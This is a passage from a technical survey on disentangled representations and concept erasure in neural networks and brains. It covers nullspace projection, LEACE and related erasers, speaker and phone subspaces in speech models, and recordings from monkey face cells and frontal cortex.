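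Karkada and colleagues found that the circular geometry of the months persisted even after they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. They prove that this happens when a hidden variable, such as the time of year, controls how the words co-occur.

### The argument that trained networks are fractured

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that good performance implies a well-organized representation. They propose that conventional training often produces "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if the network uses disconnected mechanisms for the same concept in different contexts, such as for the same arithmetic in calculus and in physics. It is entangled if functions that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing hair colour in an image also changes the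 leaves in the background.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from very small networks that each produce one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so researchers can display the activity of every hidden neuron as an image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a project in which networks evolved through a search with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained others by gradient descent to produce the same pictures, including a skull. The outputs matched, but the hidden images were far more disorganized in the trained networks. Varying a single weight in the evolved networks tended to change meaningful features of the picture, but this worked much less well in the trained ones.

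Fracture would be a problem for linear decoders even if the network encoded colour cleanly within each context. A decoder trained on contexts where colour is stored along one set of directions would fail in contexts where it is stored along another. The additive model of Uselis and colleagues would also miss these context-dependent codes, so fracture may explain some of the variance that the model does not.

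The evidence does not establish that large models have this problem. Kumar and colleagues only hypothesize that they do, and a network that draws a single picture has little in common with one trained on billions of images or sentences. They also compare individual neurons and weights, whereas the subspaces of a linear disentangled representation can each involve all the neurons. The neuron images could therefore look disorganized even when a linear decoder can easily read the code. Testing the hypothesis in a large model would require training decoders in one context and applying them in many others, and searching for separate mechanisms that compute the same thing.

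## Experiments that delete a factor from text and speech representations

Researchers can test directly whether a projection removes a nuisance by applying it and checking what remains, whereas angles between directions give only indirect evidence. They collect vectors labeled with the nuisance, such as who is speaking in a recording, and estimate which directions carry it. They project those directions out, then train new decoders on the result, some to recover the nuisance and others to perform the task. If the 2022 claim by Higgins and colleagues holds, the nuisance decoders should fail and the task decoders should do about as well as before.

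These experiments need labels but no transformations. They don't test whether changing the speaker multiplies the representation by a matrix, so the results bear on the claim about projections but not the claim about linear actions.

### Removing one decoder after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection in *Null It Out*. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the factor, then projects every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. That classifier can no longer predict the factor, but a new one may, so the method repeats both steps until linear classifiers do no better than chance. For a yes-or-no factor, each round removes one dimension.

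They applied it to word embeddings, using thousands of words with strong male or female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked differences, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%.

Removing a factor can take many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, which have only 768 coordinates. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

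A small example from *LEACE* helps explain why the method removes so much. Let x₁ and the factor z be independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let x₂ = x₁ + z. The code (x₁, x₂) has four equally likely values.

| Code | z | After one round of nullspace projection | After removing the vertical direction | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
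| (1, 0) | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The linear classifier with the widest gap between the classes has weights proportional to (−1, 1), because x₂ − x₁ = z. Projecting out that direction moves all four points onto a diagonal line, where a threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 still classifies three of them correctly. A second round removes the diagonal direction too, which also deletes x₁, even though x₁ is unrelated to z.

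Yao and colleagues point out that a decoder's weights are a different kind of object from a direction in the representation. Nullspace projection removes the weights, but the averages of the two classes differ along another direction. These averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so removing only the vertical direction erases z and keeps x₁. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes this single projection and reports that it protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, while disturbing the rest of the space less.

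### The condition for linear erasure

The main theorem of *LEACE* explains why one projection is enough. Let X be the representation and Z the factor, coded with one 0-or-1 coordinate per class. The factor is linearly erased, meaning that no linear decoder achieves a lower convex loss than a constant guess, exactly when

Cov(X, Z) = 0.

For classes, this is the same as saying that every class has the same average vector. The example with the angle θ already relied on one half of this result, that equal averages defeat every linear decoder. The other half is that unequal averages always help some decoder. For a yes-or-no factor, take the best constant guess, which assigns the probability p = E[Z] to every input. The slope of the log loss with respect to the decoder's weights at that point is

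E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z).

If the covariance between the representation and the factor isn't zero, moving the decoder's weights slightly from zero in the direction of that covariance lowers the loss, so a linear decoder can predict the factor better than a constant guess.

A matrix P changes the covariance to P·Cov(X, Z). It therefore erases the factor exactly when it sends the columns of Cov(X, Z) to zero, which leaves its range open. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the map that changes the vectors least on average:

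r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average vector, W is the whitening matrix that gives the data equal variance in every direction, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and Π projects orthogonally onto the columns of W·Cov(X, Z). If the factor has two values, with covariance vector c, and the covariance matrix Σ of X is invertible, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

The vector Σ⁻¹c is proportional to the weights of the least-squares linear decoder for the factor. The eraser thus reads the factor with that decoder and subtracts a matching multiple of c. In the example, μ = 0, c = (0, 1) and

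```
Σ = [ 1  1 ]     Σ⁻¹ = [  2  -1 ]     Σ⁻¹c = [ -1 ]
    [ 1  2 ]           [ -1   1 ]            [  1 ]
```

Since cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 1, the formula gives r(x) = (x₁, x₂ − (x₂ − x₁)) = (x₁, x₁). The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for the orthogonal projection to (x₁, 0). LEACE changes x less because x₁ partly predicts x₂, so it can replace x₂ with a prediction from x₁ instead of zero.

LEACE removed one dimension from BERT's vectors for the biographies, which reduced the accuracy of linear gender classifiers to chance. Accuracy in predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, or to 78.1% after refitting the profession classifier.

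If all 512 states of the grid world are equally common and the labels distinguish all eight colours, the average vectors for the colours differ only within the colour plane, and their differences span it. LEACE then removes only that plane, as the projection Q does. The same holds for any disentangled code with independent factors. Because the nuisance's part of the vector depends only on the nuisance, no decoder, linear or nonlinear, can recover the nuisance afterwards.

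This guarantee requires labels that distinguish every value of the factor. If the labels only mark whether the column is odd or even, both classes have the same average vector, so LEACE leaves the two-coordinate circle code unchanged and a non-linear decoder can still recover the label perfectly.

### Speakers and speech sounds

Anyone can say any word, so a speech recogniser should separate what is said from who is speaking, and ignore the speaker. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) studied two versions of CPC and one of APC, which are models that learn from unlabeled audio by predicting what comes next. Each model produces a vector of 256 or 512 coordinates for every hundredth of a second.

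The recordings came from 40 people reading English aloud. Liu and colleagues averaged the vectors for each speaker and, separately, for each of 39 phones, the basic speech sounds. They found the main directions of variation within each set of averages. In the larger CPC model, they matched each of the top 20 speaker directions with the most similar phone direction. The average absolute cosine between matched directions was 0.13 and the largest was 0.26, which correspond to angles of about 83° and 75°.

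In 512 dimensions, the best match among a few dozen random directions would have a cosine of about 0.1, so untrained models are again the better comparison. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the first two speaker and phone directions of an untrained CPC model were strongly aligned. Its measure removes the speaker directions one by one, most important first, and tracks how much of the variance among the phone averages remains. All six trained models tested scored high on this measure.

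The separation was incomplete. Liu and colleagues averaged the vectors for each combination of speaker and phone, and found that two of the top three directions of variation distinguished men from women but also carried some phonetic information.

To remove speaker information, the researchers projected out all 40 speaker directions. They trained linear classifiers to predict the speaker or the phone from a single vector, and also ran a test that required no training. In that test, a and x are recordings of the same three-phone sequence, such as "aba", and b is a recording of a slightly different one, such as "apa". The model makes an error if x is closer to b than to a. In the harder version, x comes from a different speaker than a and b.

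| Model | Speaker errors | Phone errors | Three-phone errors across speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC, large | 0.45% → 82.3% | 25.2% → 25.4% | 4.11% → 3.77% |
| CPC, small | 10.2% → 84.7% | 36.5% → 37.2% | 8.10% → 6.73% |
| APC | 15.5% → 85.5% | 36.3% → 36.8% | 9.83% → 9.24% |

Removing speaker information barely affected the phone classifiers, as the claim predicts. It could hardly have helped them, since a linear classifier can already ignore the speaker directions by giving them zero weight. The three-phone test compares distances, which depend on every direction, so removing a nuisance factor can improve the result. On this test, the small CPC model's errors across speakers fell by about a sixth.

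Liu and colleagues describe the speaker information as nearly all gone, but the classifier for the large CPC model still named the right speaker in about 18% of cases. That is about seven times the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 speakers.

To test whether a speaker subspace also works for new people, Liu and colleagues estimated one from 251 other speakers and applied it to the original 40. Speaker errors rose to between 65% and 69%, so the projection removed less speaker information than one fitted to the same people. On a further 40 speakers, it still reduced three-phone errors across speakers, from 4.22% to 4.01% for the large CPC model, from 7.48% to 6.37% for the small one and from 9.47% to 8.98% for APC. In the large CPC model, removing more than about 50 directions removed little more information about new speakers and began to increase the three-phone errors, a sign that the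 later directions described the individuals in the training set.

Subtracting each recording's average vector is a simpler alternative to projection. It made the speaker slightly harder to identify in all three models, and for APC it also gave fewer three-phone errors across speakers. Projection gave fewer of these errors for both CPC models.

Mohamed and colleagues also compared layers within each model. Layers where the phone averages kept more variance after the speaker directions were removed tended to have higher phone accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 in the five transformers. Accuracy was more strongly correlated with how evenly the phone averages spread over the available directions, at 0.94 across all models and layers. A linear decoder's accuracy therefore seems to depend less on how well the task factor is separated from the nuisance than on how the task factor itself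 is arranged.

Other researchers have extended the work to newer models. *Eta-WavLM* (2025) uses a linear equation to remove speaker information from WavLM's vectors and reports a large drop in speaker classification accuracy. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) notes that the earlier evidence for orthogonality depends on one method of estimating the subspaces. It compares several methods on HuBERT, using different speakers for estimation and testing. Liu and colleagues used only linear classifiers in their experiments, so a more powerful decoder might still identify the speaker.

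### Recovery by non-linear decoders

In text, a more powerful decoder can often recover the deleted factor. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of nullspace projection to reduce linear classifiers to chance on the gendered words. They then trained a network with one hidden layer on the same projected vectors, and it recovered the gender association with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also non-linear, did no better than chance, so if one non-linear decoder fails, another may still succeed.

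*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tests LEACE on a larger scale, using images. The test covers four pretrained encoders and 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, one attribute is the task and the other is the one to erase. The scores are AUROCs, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Decoder for the erased attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the vectors used to fit the eraser | exactly 0.5 |
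| Linear, on new images | 0.54–0.55 |
| Non-linear network, on new images | 0.86–0.90 |

The theorem guarantees the score of 0.5 in the first row, whatever the encoder had learned. The last row shows that most of the information remained.

If these codes were disentangled, the attributes independent and the labels complete, a non-linear decoder could not predict an attribute after LEACE erased it. At least one of these conditions must fail, and the experiment doesn't determine which. A yes-or-no label for smiling covers many kinds and degrees of smile, but LEACE removes only one of 768 dimensions for it. A smile may also change the vector differently in different faces, or the decoder may predict it from attributes that often accompany it.

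One reply is to erase non-linearly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replace the covariance with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and smooth functions of the factor. From n examples, one can estimate it as

HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH),

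where K holds the similarity of every two representations, L the similarity of their factor values, and H subtracts averages. With suitable measures of similarity, the true value is zero only if the representation and the factor are independent, in which case no decoder can recover the factor.

Earlier kernel methods applied a linear eraser after a fixed non-linear transformation, so they protect only against linear decoders that use the same transformation. Akbari and colleagues instead train a network whose output has low HSIC, a measure of dependence, with the unwanted factor and high HSIC with the original representation and, if labels are available, with the task. They then re-express the output using functions that are informative about what they want to keep and uncorrelated with the unwanted factor, and repeat both steps. Making small changes over several rounds gives the method more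 chances to preserve task information than making one large change.

Tests of Obliviator used biographies, with gender as the unwanted factor, and two sets of tweets, with race as the unwanted factor. On fine-tuned BERT vectors, the best earlier methods left non-linear decoders 12 to 14 percentage points above chance at predicting the unwanted factor, while Obliviator brought them close to chance. For the tweets, task accuracy fell only slightly when task labels guided the erasure. Removing gender from BERT's biography vectors reduced profession accuracy more, but the drop was mild with vectors from DeepSeek, a larger language model.

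Akbari and colleagues conclude that more capable models have better disentangled representations. They infer this from how well the erasure worked, without measuring disentanglement separately. DeepSeek's vectors also have more coordinates than BERT's (4,096 compared with 768), which might make it easier to remove gender information while keeping the information needed for the task.

An eraser that defeats the decoders it was tested against may not defeat others. *LEACE* conjectures that no tractable method can hide a factor from every non-linear decoder without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representation might contain the factor in encrypted form, which an eraser could neither decode nor selectively remove. Obliviator's eraser is itself a non-linear network, so its results don't support the claim about projections.

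### Damage to correlated task information

Projection has a second weakness when the nuisance and the task are correlated. Ravfogel and colleagues varied this correlation in a set of tweets. The task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the factor to remove was its dialect, either African American or Standard American English. The two dialects were equally common overall, but in some conditions most of the happy tweets were in African American English and most of the sad ones were in Standard American English.

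| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% |

Some of this loss is harmless. In the last row, a classifier that used only dialect would be right 80% of the time, so part of the original 84% probably came from dialect. But the accuracy after removal is well below the 76% that the classifier reached when dialect did not predict sentiment, so the projection must have removed information about sentiment too.

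This damage occurs even when the code is perfectly disentangled. Suppose the task factor a and the nuisance b are each +1 or −1 and agree in 90% of cases, and the code is (a, b). The class averages for b are (0.8, 1) and (−0.8, −1), so LEACE removes a direction that lies partly along the task coordinate, leaving (a − 0.8b, 0).

| a | b | Share of cases | After LEACE | After erasing b within each task class |
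|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | (0.2, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | (1.8, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | (−1.8, 0) | (−1, −0.8) |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | (−0.2, 0) | (−1, −0.8) |

A linear decoder can no longer predict b, since the first coordinate averages 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0 when b is +1. But the task signal has shrunk from 1 to 0.2 in nine cases out of ten, so a little noise can hide it. The four states also still have different values, so a non-linear decoder can recover b every time. Setting the second coordinate to zero, as in the 2022 claim, leaves the task coordinate untouched, and a decoder can then only guess b from a, with 90% accuracy. Removing the nuisance subspace and making the nuisance linearly unpredictable are therefore different goals whenever the factors are correlated.

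*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a linear task score averages m₁ when the task label is yes and m₀ when it is no, and that within each label it averages the same for both values of the nuisance. Let π₁ and π₀ be the probabilities of a yes for the two nuisance values. The average scores for the two nuisance values then differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Linear erasure requires this difference to be zero, so either the task and the nuisance are unrelated or the score carries no linear task signal. A score that remains informative must carry information about the nuisance among cases with the same task label. The method from Holstege and colleagues, now known as SPLINCE, has the same limitation. It sets the range of the projection so that the covariance between the representation and the task stays unchanged. In the example, this multiplies a − 0.8b by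 about 2.8, which adds no information.

Restoring the scale of the task signal can still help a later layer that keeps its old weights. Holstege and colleagues applied SPLINCE to the last layer of three Llama language models, using sentences about professions. They wanted the choice between "he" and "she" to depend on facts, as with "waitress", and not on stereotypes, as with "plumber". The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he", so 1 means no influence.

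| Model | Stereotype score: original, LEACE, SPLINCE | Factual score: original, LEACE, SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.6, 0.85, 0.79 | 15.7, 12.1, 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.8, 0.88, 0.81 | 20.2, 16.3, 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0, 0.88, 0.82 | 19.0, 7.7, 13.4 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the influence of stereotypes, but SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence. In two models, SPLINCE raised it well above its original level, so preserving a covariance doesn't preserve the model's behaviour. Holstege and colleagues also report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers.

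Another response is to change the eraser's goal. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that gender could be linearly erased from a whole dataset yet remain readable among the nurses alone, so they trained each of their classifiers on a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* turns this idea into a formula that equalises the average vectors of the nuisance groups within each task class. The formula leaves in whatever can be guessed about the nuisance from the task label. In the example with a and b, it leaves a unchanged and replaces b with the best guess of b from a.

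The paper tests this on hospital X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the factor to erase is the presence of a chest tube, which treats that condition. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

| Decoder | Original | LEACE | Erasure within task classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, non-linear network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
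| Chest tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Erasure within classes recovered about three-quarters of the linear decoder's loss without making the tube easier to detect. A non-linear network could still detect the tube after either method. On the face attributes, most of which were only weakly related, LEACE did little damage, and the new method's advantage across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

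Perfect non-linear erasure would not remove the conflict. Suppose the task label and the nuisance are independent coin flips, and the representation encodes only whether they match. The representation is then independent of the nuisance, but anyone who also knows the task label can work out the nuisance.

### Deletion as a test of what a network uses

Interpretability researchers delete factors to test whether a network uses them. If removing the part of speech from a network's vectors changes its behaviour, this suggests that the network was using it. Researchers often check the removal by training a linear probe, a small decoder, to predict the factor from the edited vectors. But the information may remain even if the probe fails. A linear probe is guaranteed to fail on the data used to fit the eraser, and on new data a network with one hidden layer may recover the factor even when a linear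 probe cannot.

The layers after the edit are also non-linear, so they can make the factor linearly decodable again. For example, LEACE would leave the four-coordinate code z, with its task factor t and nuisance angle θ, unchanged because t is already linearly erased. But a linear probe on the outputs of the eight hidden units described earlier recovers t without error.

*LEACE* recommends fitting the erasers in sequence, from the first layer to the last, so that each one is fitted to the output of the edited layers before it. Erasers fitted separately to the unedited network may fail to remove the factor. The paper doesn't measure how much of an erased factor later layers restore.

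Linear probes detect parts of speech most easily in BERT's earlier layers. In one experiment, however, erasing this information from one layer at a time had only a mild effect on word prediction before layer 8 and the largest effect in layer 11. The paper concludes that BERT relies on this information mainly in layer 11. Another explanation is that after an early deletion, the remaining layers recompute the part of speech from the rest of the sentence.

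The opposite mistake is to attribute the whole change in behaviour to the erased factor. In the same experiment, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of nullspace projection, the older method, removed 360 and had their largest effect in layer 6. With that many dimensions missing, the network may fail for reasons unrelated to parts of speech.

To estimate such side effects, *LEACE* compares several projections on the language models LLaMA and Pythia, applying each one to the input of every layer. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte of text before the edit and stayed there when the researchers removed random subspaces of the same size. It rose to 1.73 when they removed parts of speech with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal projection with the same null space. The range of the projection matters because the network's weights stay fixed, and SAL alone would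 have greatly exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech. As an oblique projection, LEACE can stretch vectors, and at certain layers of some models they grew until the computation failed. The researchers fixed this by mixing in just enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising.

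## Recordings from animal and human brains

Higgins and colleagues' 2022 review applies its claim to brains as well as artificial networks. In DiCarlo and Cox's account of vision, a single downstream neuron can act as a linear decoder by summing its weighted inputs. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) recorded from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. They found that learned weighted sums of the firing rates there accurately predicted how well people recognised objects.

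### Face cells that respond along one axis

The review contrasts two ideas about how neurons at the end of visual processing respond to faces. In one, an exemplar cell fires most for one preferred face and less as faces differ more from it. In the other, an axis cell's firing rate rises steadily as faces change along one direction, such as head shape, and stays constant as they change along the others.

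Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, found axis cells in the face patches of macaques, which are small regions of IT that respond more to faces than to other objects. According to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*, they recorded 205 neurons in two monkeys and used 2,000 faces, each described by its position on 50 axes. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the formula for a cell's response:

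r = c·f + c₀,

where f lists the features of the face, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, c is the cell's preferred axis and c₀ is a constant. Each cell is therefore a linear decoder of facial features. With 50 features, a face can change in 49 independent directions without affecting a given cell. Chang and Tsao tested this with artificial faces that looked drastically different but produced identical responses in single cells.

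If a population of cells has enough different axes, a weighted sum of their responses can recover any of the features. The features come from the researchers' model of faces, not from the neurons that provide input to the face cells. The formula shows that a cell's output is linear in those features, but not whether its inputs already have a linear format.

Rossion and Taubert (2017) dispute the claim that Chang and Tsao "cracked the code" of face recognition. They point out that neuroscientists had long known that firing rates in IT vary between faces, and that hardly anyone had seriously proposed that each face has its own neuron. They question the importance of the result more than the linear fit. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports a limit on that fit. Face cells had different preferred axes for faces and for other objects when the researchers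 described both by the same 60 features. A decoder fitted to responses to objects may therefore fail on faces, which is the problem that Kumar and colleagues expect from fractured representations.

### Matching single cells to disentangled coordinates

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) compared 159 face cells with the coordinates of β-VAEs, autoencoders with a penalty that encourages independent coordinates. For each cell, they fitted a regression predicting its firing rate from all the coordinates. Their alignment score is high when a single coordinate receives nearly all the weight, much as DCI disentanglement is high when a coordinate matters for only one factor.

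The β-VAEs scored higher than all the rival models, including the hand-built face model with 50 features. They matched the score of small groups of real neurons compared with the full set. Across 400 β-VAEs, alignment correlated at 0.96 with a measure of disentanglement. When the researchers replaced the cells' firing rates with random weighted mixtures, alignment fell sharply. An invertible mixture would not change the information a linear decoder can extract, so these results concern the roles of individual neurons, which the 2018 definition does not specify.

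The team also reconstructed new faces from the firing rates of only 12 neurons, whereas two less disentangled autoencoders needed 27 and 30. However, the β-VAEs captured only some of the ways faces differ and explained less of the neurons' total variance than several rival models. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* reports a similar gap in another disentangled model, which apparently learned no coordinates for details such as the size and position of the eyes. The macaque experiment also provides little evidence about nuisances, because all the pictures were cropped frontal views under normal lighting.

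### Separating or discarding nuisance information

Lindsey and Issa come closest to testing the claim about projections. They reanalysed the recordings from Majaj and colleagues, in which objects varied in identity and, independently, in pose and background. A brain area could discard the pose of an object or store it in directions that do not affect identity. To distinguish these strategies, they defined two scores for each factor:

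factorization = 1 − (variance the factor causes within the other factors' subspace) / (all the variance it causes)

invariance = 1 − (variance the factor causes) / (variance all factors cause)

The other factors' subspace consists of the main directions that account for 90% of the variance those factors cause. Suppose pose causes 10 units of variance, 2 of them within that subspace, and all factors together cause 40. Pose then has a factorization of 0.8 and an invariance of 0.75. Halving the variance from pose in every direction would raise its invariance to 0.86 but leave its factorization at 0.8.

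Factorization and invariance both increased from V4, an earlier visual area, to IT. To find out whether factorization helps a linear decoder, Lindsey and Issa artificially reduced it in recordings from 128 sites in each area. They calculated the average response to each of 64 objects and the scatter of responses around it. They then rotated the set of averages so that the main differences between objects lay along the main directions of scatter, without changing the amount of either. Invariance stayed the same, but decoders became much worse at identifying the objects.

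The angle between identity and nuisance directions therefore matters, even when the amount of nuisance variance is fixed. But the rotation creates a nearly worst-case arrangement. Lindsey and Issa compare the rotation to flattening a square until all four corners lie on a line. The test shows that the brain's arrangement is much better than this one, but not how close it is to the best. Lindsey and Issa also did not project out the nuisance directions and retrain the decoders, which Liu and colleagues did with speech.

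To examine more factors, Lindsey and Issa measured factorization and invariance in many artificial networks and checked which networks best predicted 12 sets of neural, brain-imaging and behavioural data from monkeys and humans. Networks that factorized background, lighting, pose and camera viewpoint more strongly tended to predict the data better. Greater invariance to background and lighting also went with better predictions, but greater invariance to pose and viewpoint did not. This suggests that the visual system keeps pose and viewpoint in separate directions and discards more of the information about background and lighting. Lindsey and Issa describe their evidence as mainly correlational. Neither score depends on how a factor's values are arranged within its subspace, so the scores provide no evidence of a linear action.

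### Testing a decoder under new conditions

Outside the visual system, the most detailed evidence comes from Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They trained two monkeys on a task with four abstract pictures. After each picture, the monkey had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a drink for two pictures and nothing for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. The correct action reversed for all four pictures, and the reward changed for two.

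The context is the set of rules in force. In the trials that Bernardi and colleagues analysed, nothing on the screen indicated the context, so the monkeys had to infer it from recent outcomes. After experiencing a change of rules with one picture, they did better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they had not simply relearned each picture separately.

Four pictures in two contexts give eight conditions, one for each combination of context, reward and action. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. They then trained linear decoders on some conditions and tested them on others. For example, they might train a decoder to identify the context in rewarded conditions and test it on unrewarded ones. The cross-condition generalization performance is the average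 accuracy over all such splits of the conditions.

A decoder is easier to generalize to new trials from the conditions it was trained on than to conditions left out of training. If the eight conditions had random positions in the activity space of many neurons, a linear decoder could still separate the two contexts, but what it learned from rewarded conditions would not help with unrewarded ones. In an additive code with directions at right angles, what it learned would carry over, because a change of context always adds the same vector.

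Just before each new picture appeared, decoders for the previous trial's context and reward generalized in all three areas. Decoders for the action generalized only in the two frontal areas, although an ordinary decoder could also read the action from the hippocampus. After the picture appeared, an ordinary decoder identified the context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition accuracy was at chance. So even when a variable is linearly decodable, a decoder trained on some conditions may fail on new ones where the other factors differ.

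Both scores for context were lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes:

| Area | Fall in cross-condition accuracy | Fall in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

Only the falls in cross-condition accuracy were statistically significant, and Bernardi and colleagues conclude that the monkeys' performance is related to the format of the code. However, the falls in ordinary accuracy were similar in size, especially in the frontal areas, and differed mainly in being estimated less precisely. The data therefore don't establish that mistakes affected the format of the information more than its amount.

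The monkeys had practised all eight conditions, so the held-out ones were new only to the decoder. The researchers also combined neurons from different recording sessions, so their decoders were not tested with the noise that neurons share when they fire together.

### How many distinctions a linear decoder can learn

There are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. Three of these divisions correspond to context, reward and action, and most of the rest are arbitrary. Shattering dimensionality describes how many of the divisions a linear decoder can learn. Bernardi and colleagues measure it as the decoder's average accuracy over all 35, so it is 0.5 at chance and 1 if the decoder learns every division perfectly.

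In a disentangled code with one coordinate per factor, the eight conditions lie at the corners of a box. A linear decoder can then perfectly learn only seven of the 35 ways to divide the conditions into two groups of four. Three of these divisions correspond to the factors, and the other four each separate one corner and its three neighbours from the rest. For another 24 divisions, the best linear decoder classifies seven of the eight corners correctly, and for the remaining four it classifies six. Its average accuracy across all 35 divisions, without noise, is 31/35, or about 0.89.

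| Time | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal | Anterior cingulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the picture | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| After the picture | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

These averages alone do not rule out a box, but real neurons are noisy, so Bernardi and colleagues simulated noisy boxes whose side lengths reproduced the measured cross-condition accuracy. In all three areas, the measured shattering dimensionality was higher than in any of the 100 simulated boxes and exceeded their average by more than ten standard deviations. So the codes were not perfectly disentangled, although several factors passed the cross-condition test.

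Bernardi and colleagues found a similar combination in an artificial network trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. Of the 35 ways to divide the eight digits into two equal groups, only these two had cross-condition accuracy significantly above chance. Linear decoders could still learn nearly all 35, with a shattering dimensionality of 0.96.

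### The case for mixing factors

The monkeys' task illustrates why a brain might need to mix factors. Suppose pictures A and B require a release in the first context and a hold in the second, while C and D require the opposite. The correct action is an exclusive-or of the context and the picture's pair. No linear decoder can read an exclusive-or from an additive code, so some neurons must combine the two factors non-linearly before the monkey can choose correctly.

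A neuron has linear mixed selectivity if its firing rate is a weighted sum of several factors. A population of such neurons can still have a disentangled code. With non-linear mixed selectivity, the effect of one factor depends on another. For instance, a neuron might fire only for picture A in the first context.

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that highly specialized neurons produce low-dimensional codes, which prevent a linear readout from generating several responses that depend on more than one factor. Non-linear mixing adds dimensions, so the same kind of readout can produce many more responses. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue that this mixing can also protect against noise, and note that most brain areas mix features non-linearly to some degree.

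Recordings from error trials provide further support. Rigotti, Barak, Warden and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, found that the dimensionality of prefrontal activity in monkeys collapsed on these trials. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result from mice whose correct turn depended on the exclusive-or of two cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, each cell carried 86% less information about the exclusive-or when the mice turned the wrong way.

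Cross-condition accuracy also fell when monkeys made mistakes, so error trials can't show which property matters more. Experiments that change the code directly are more informative. In *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, high-frequency stimulation raised the dimensionality of cortical activity and lowered cross-condition accuracy. But stimulation can also disturb other aspects of neural activity, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the code's format.

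### Codes between the two extremes

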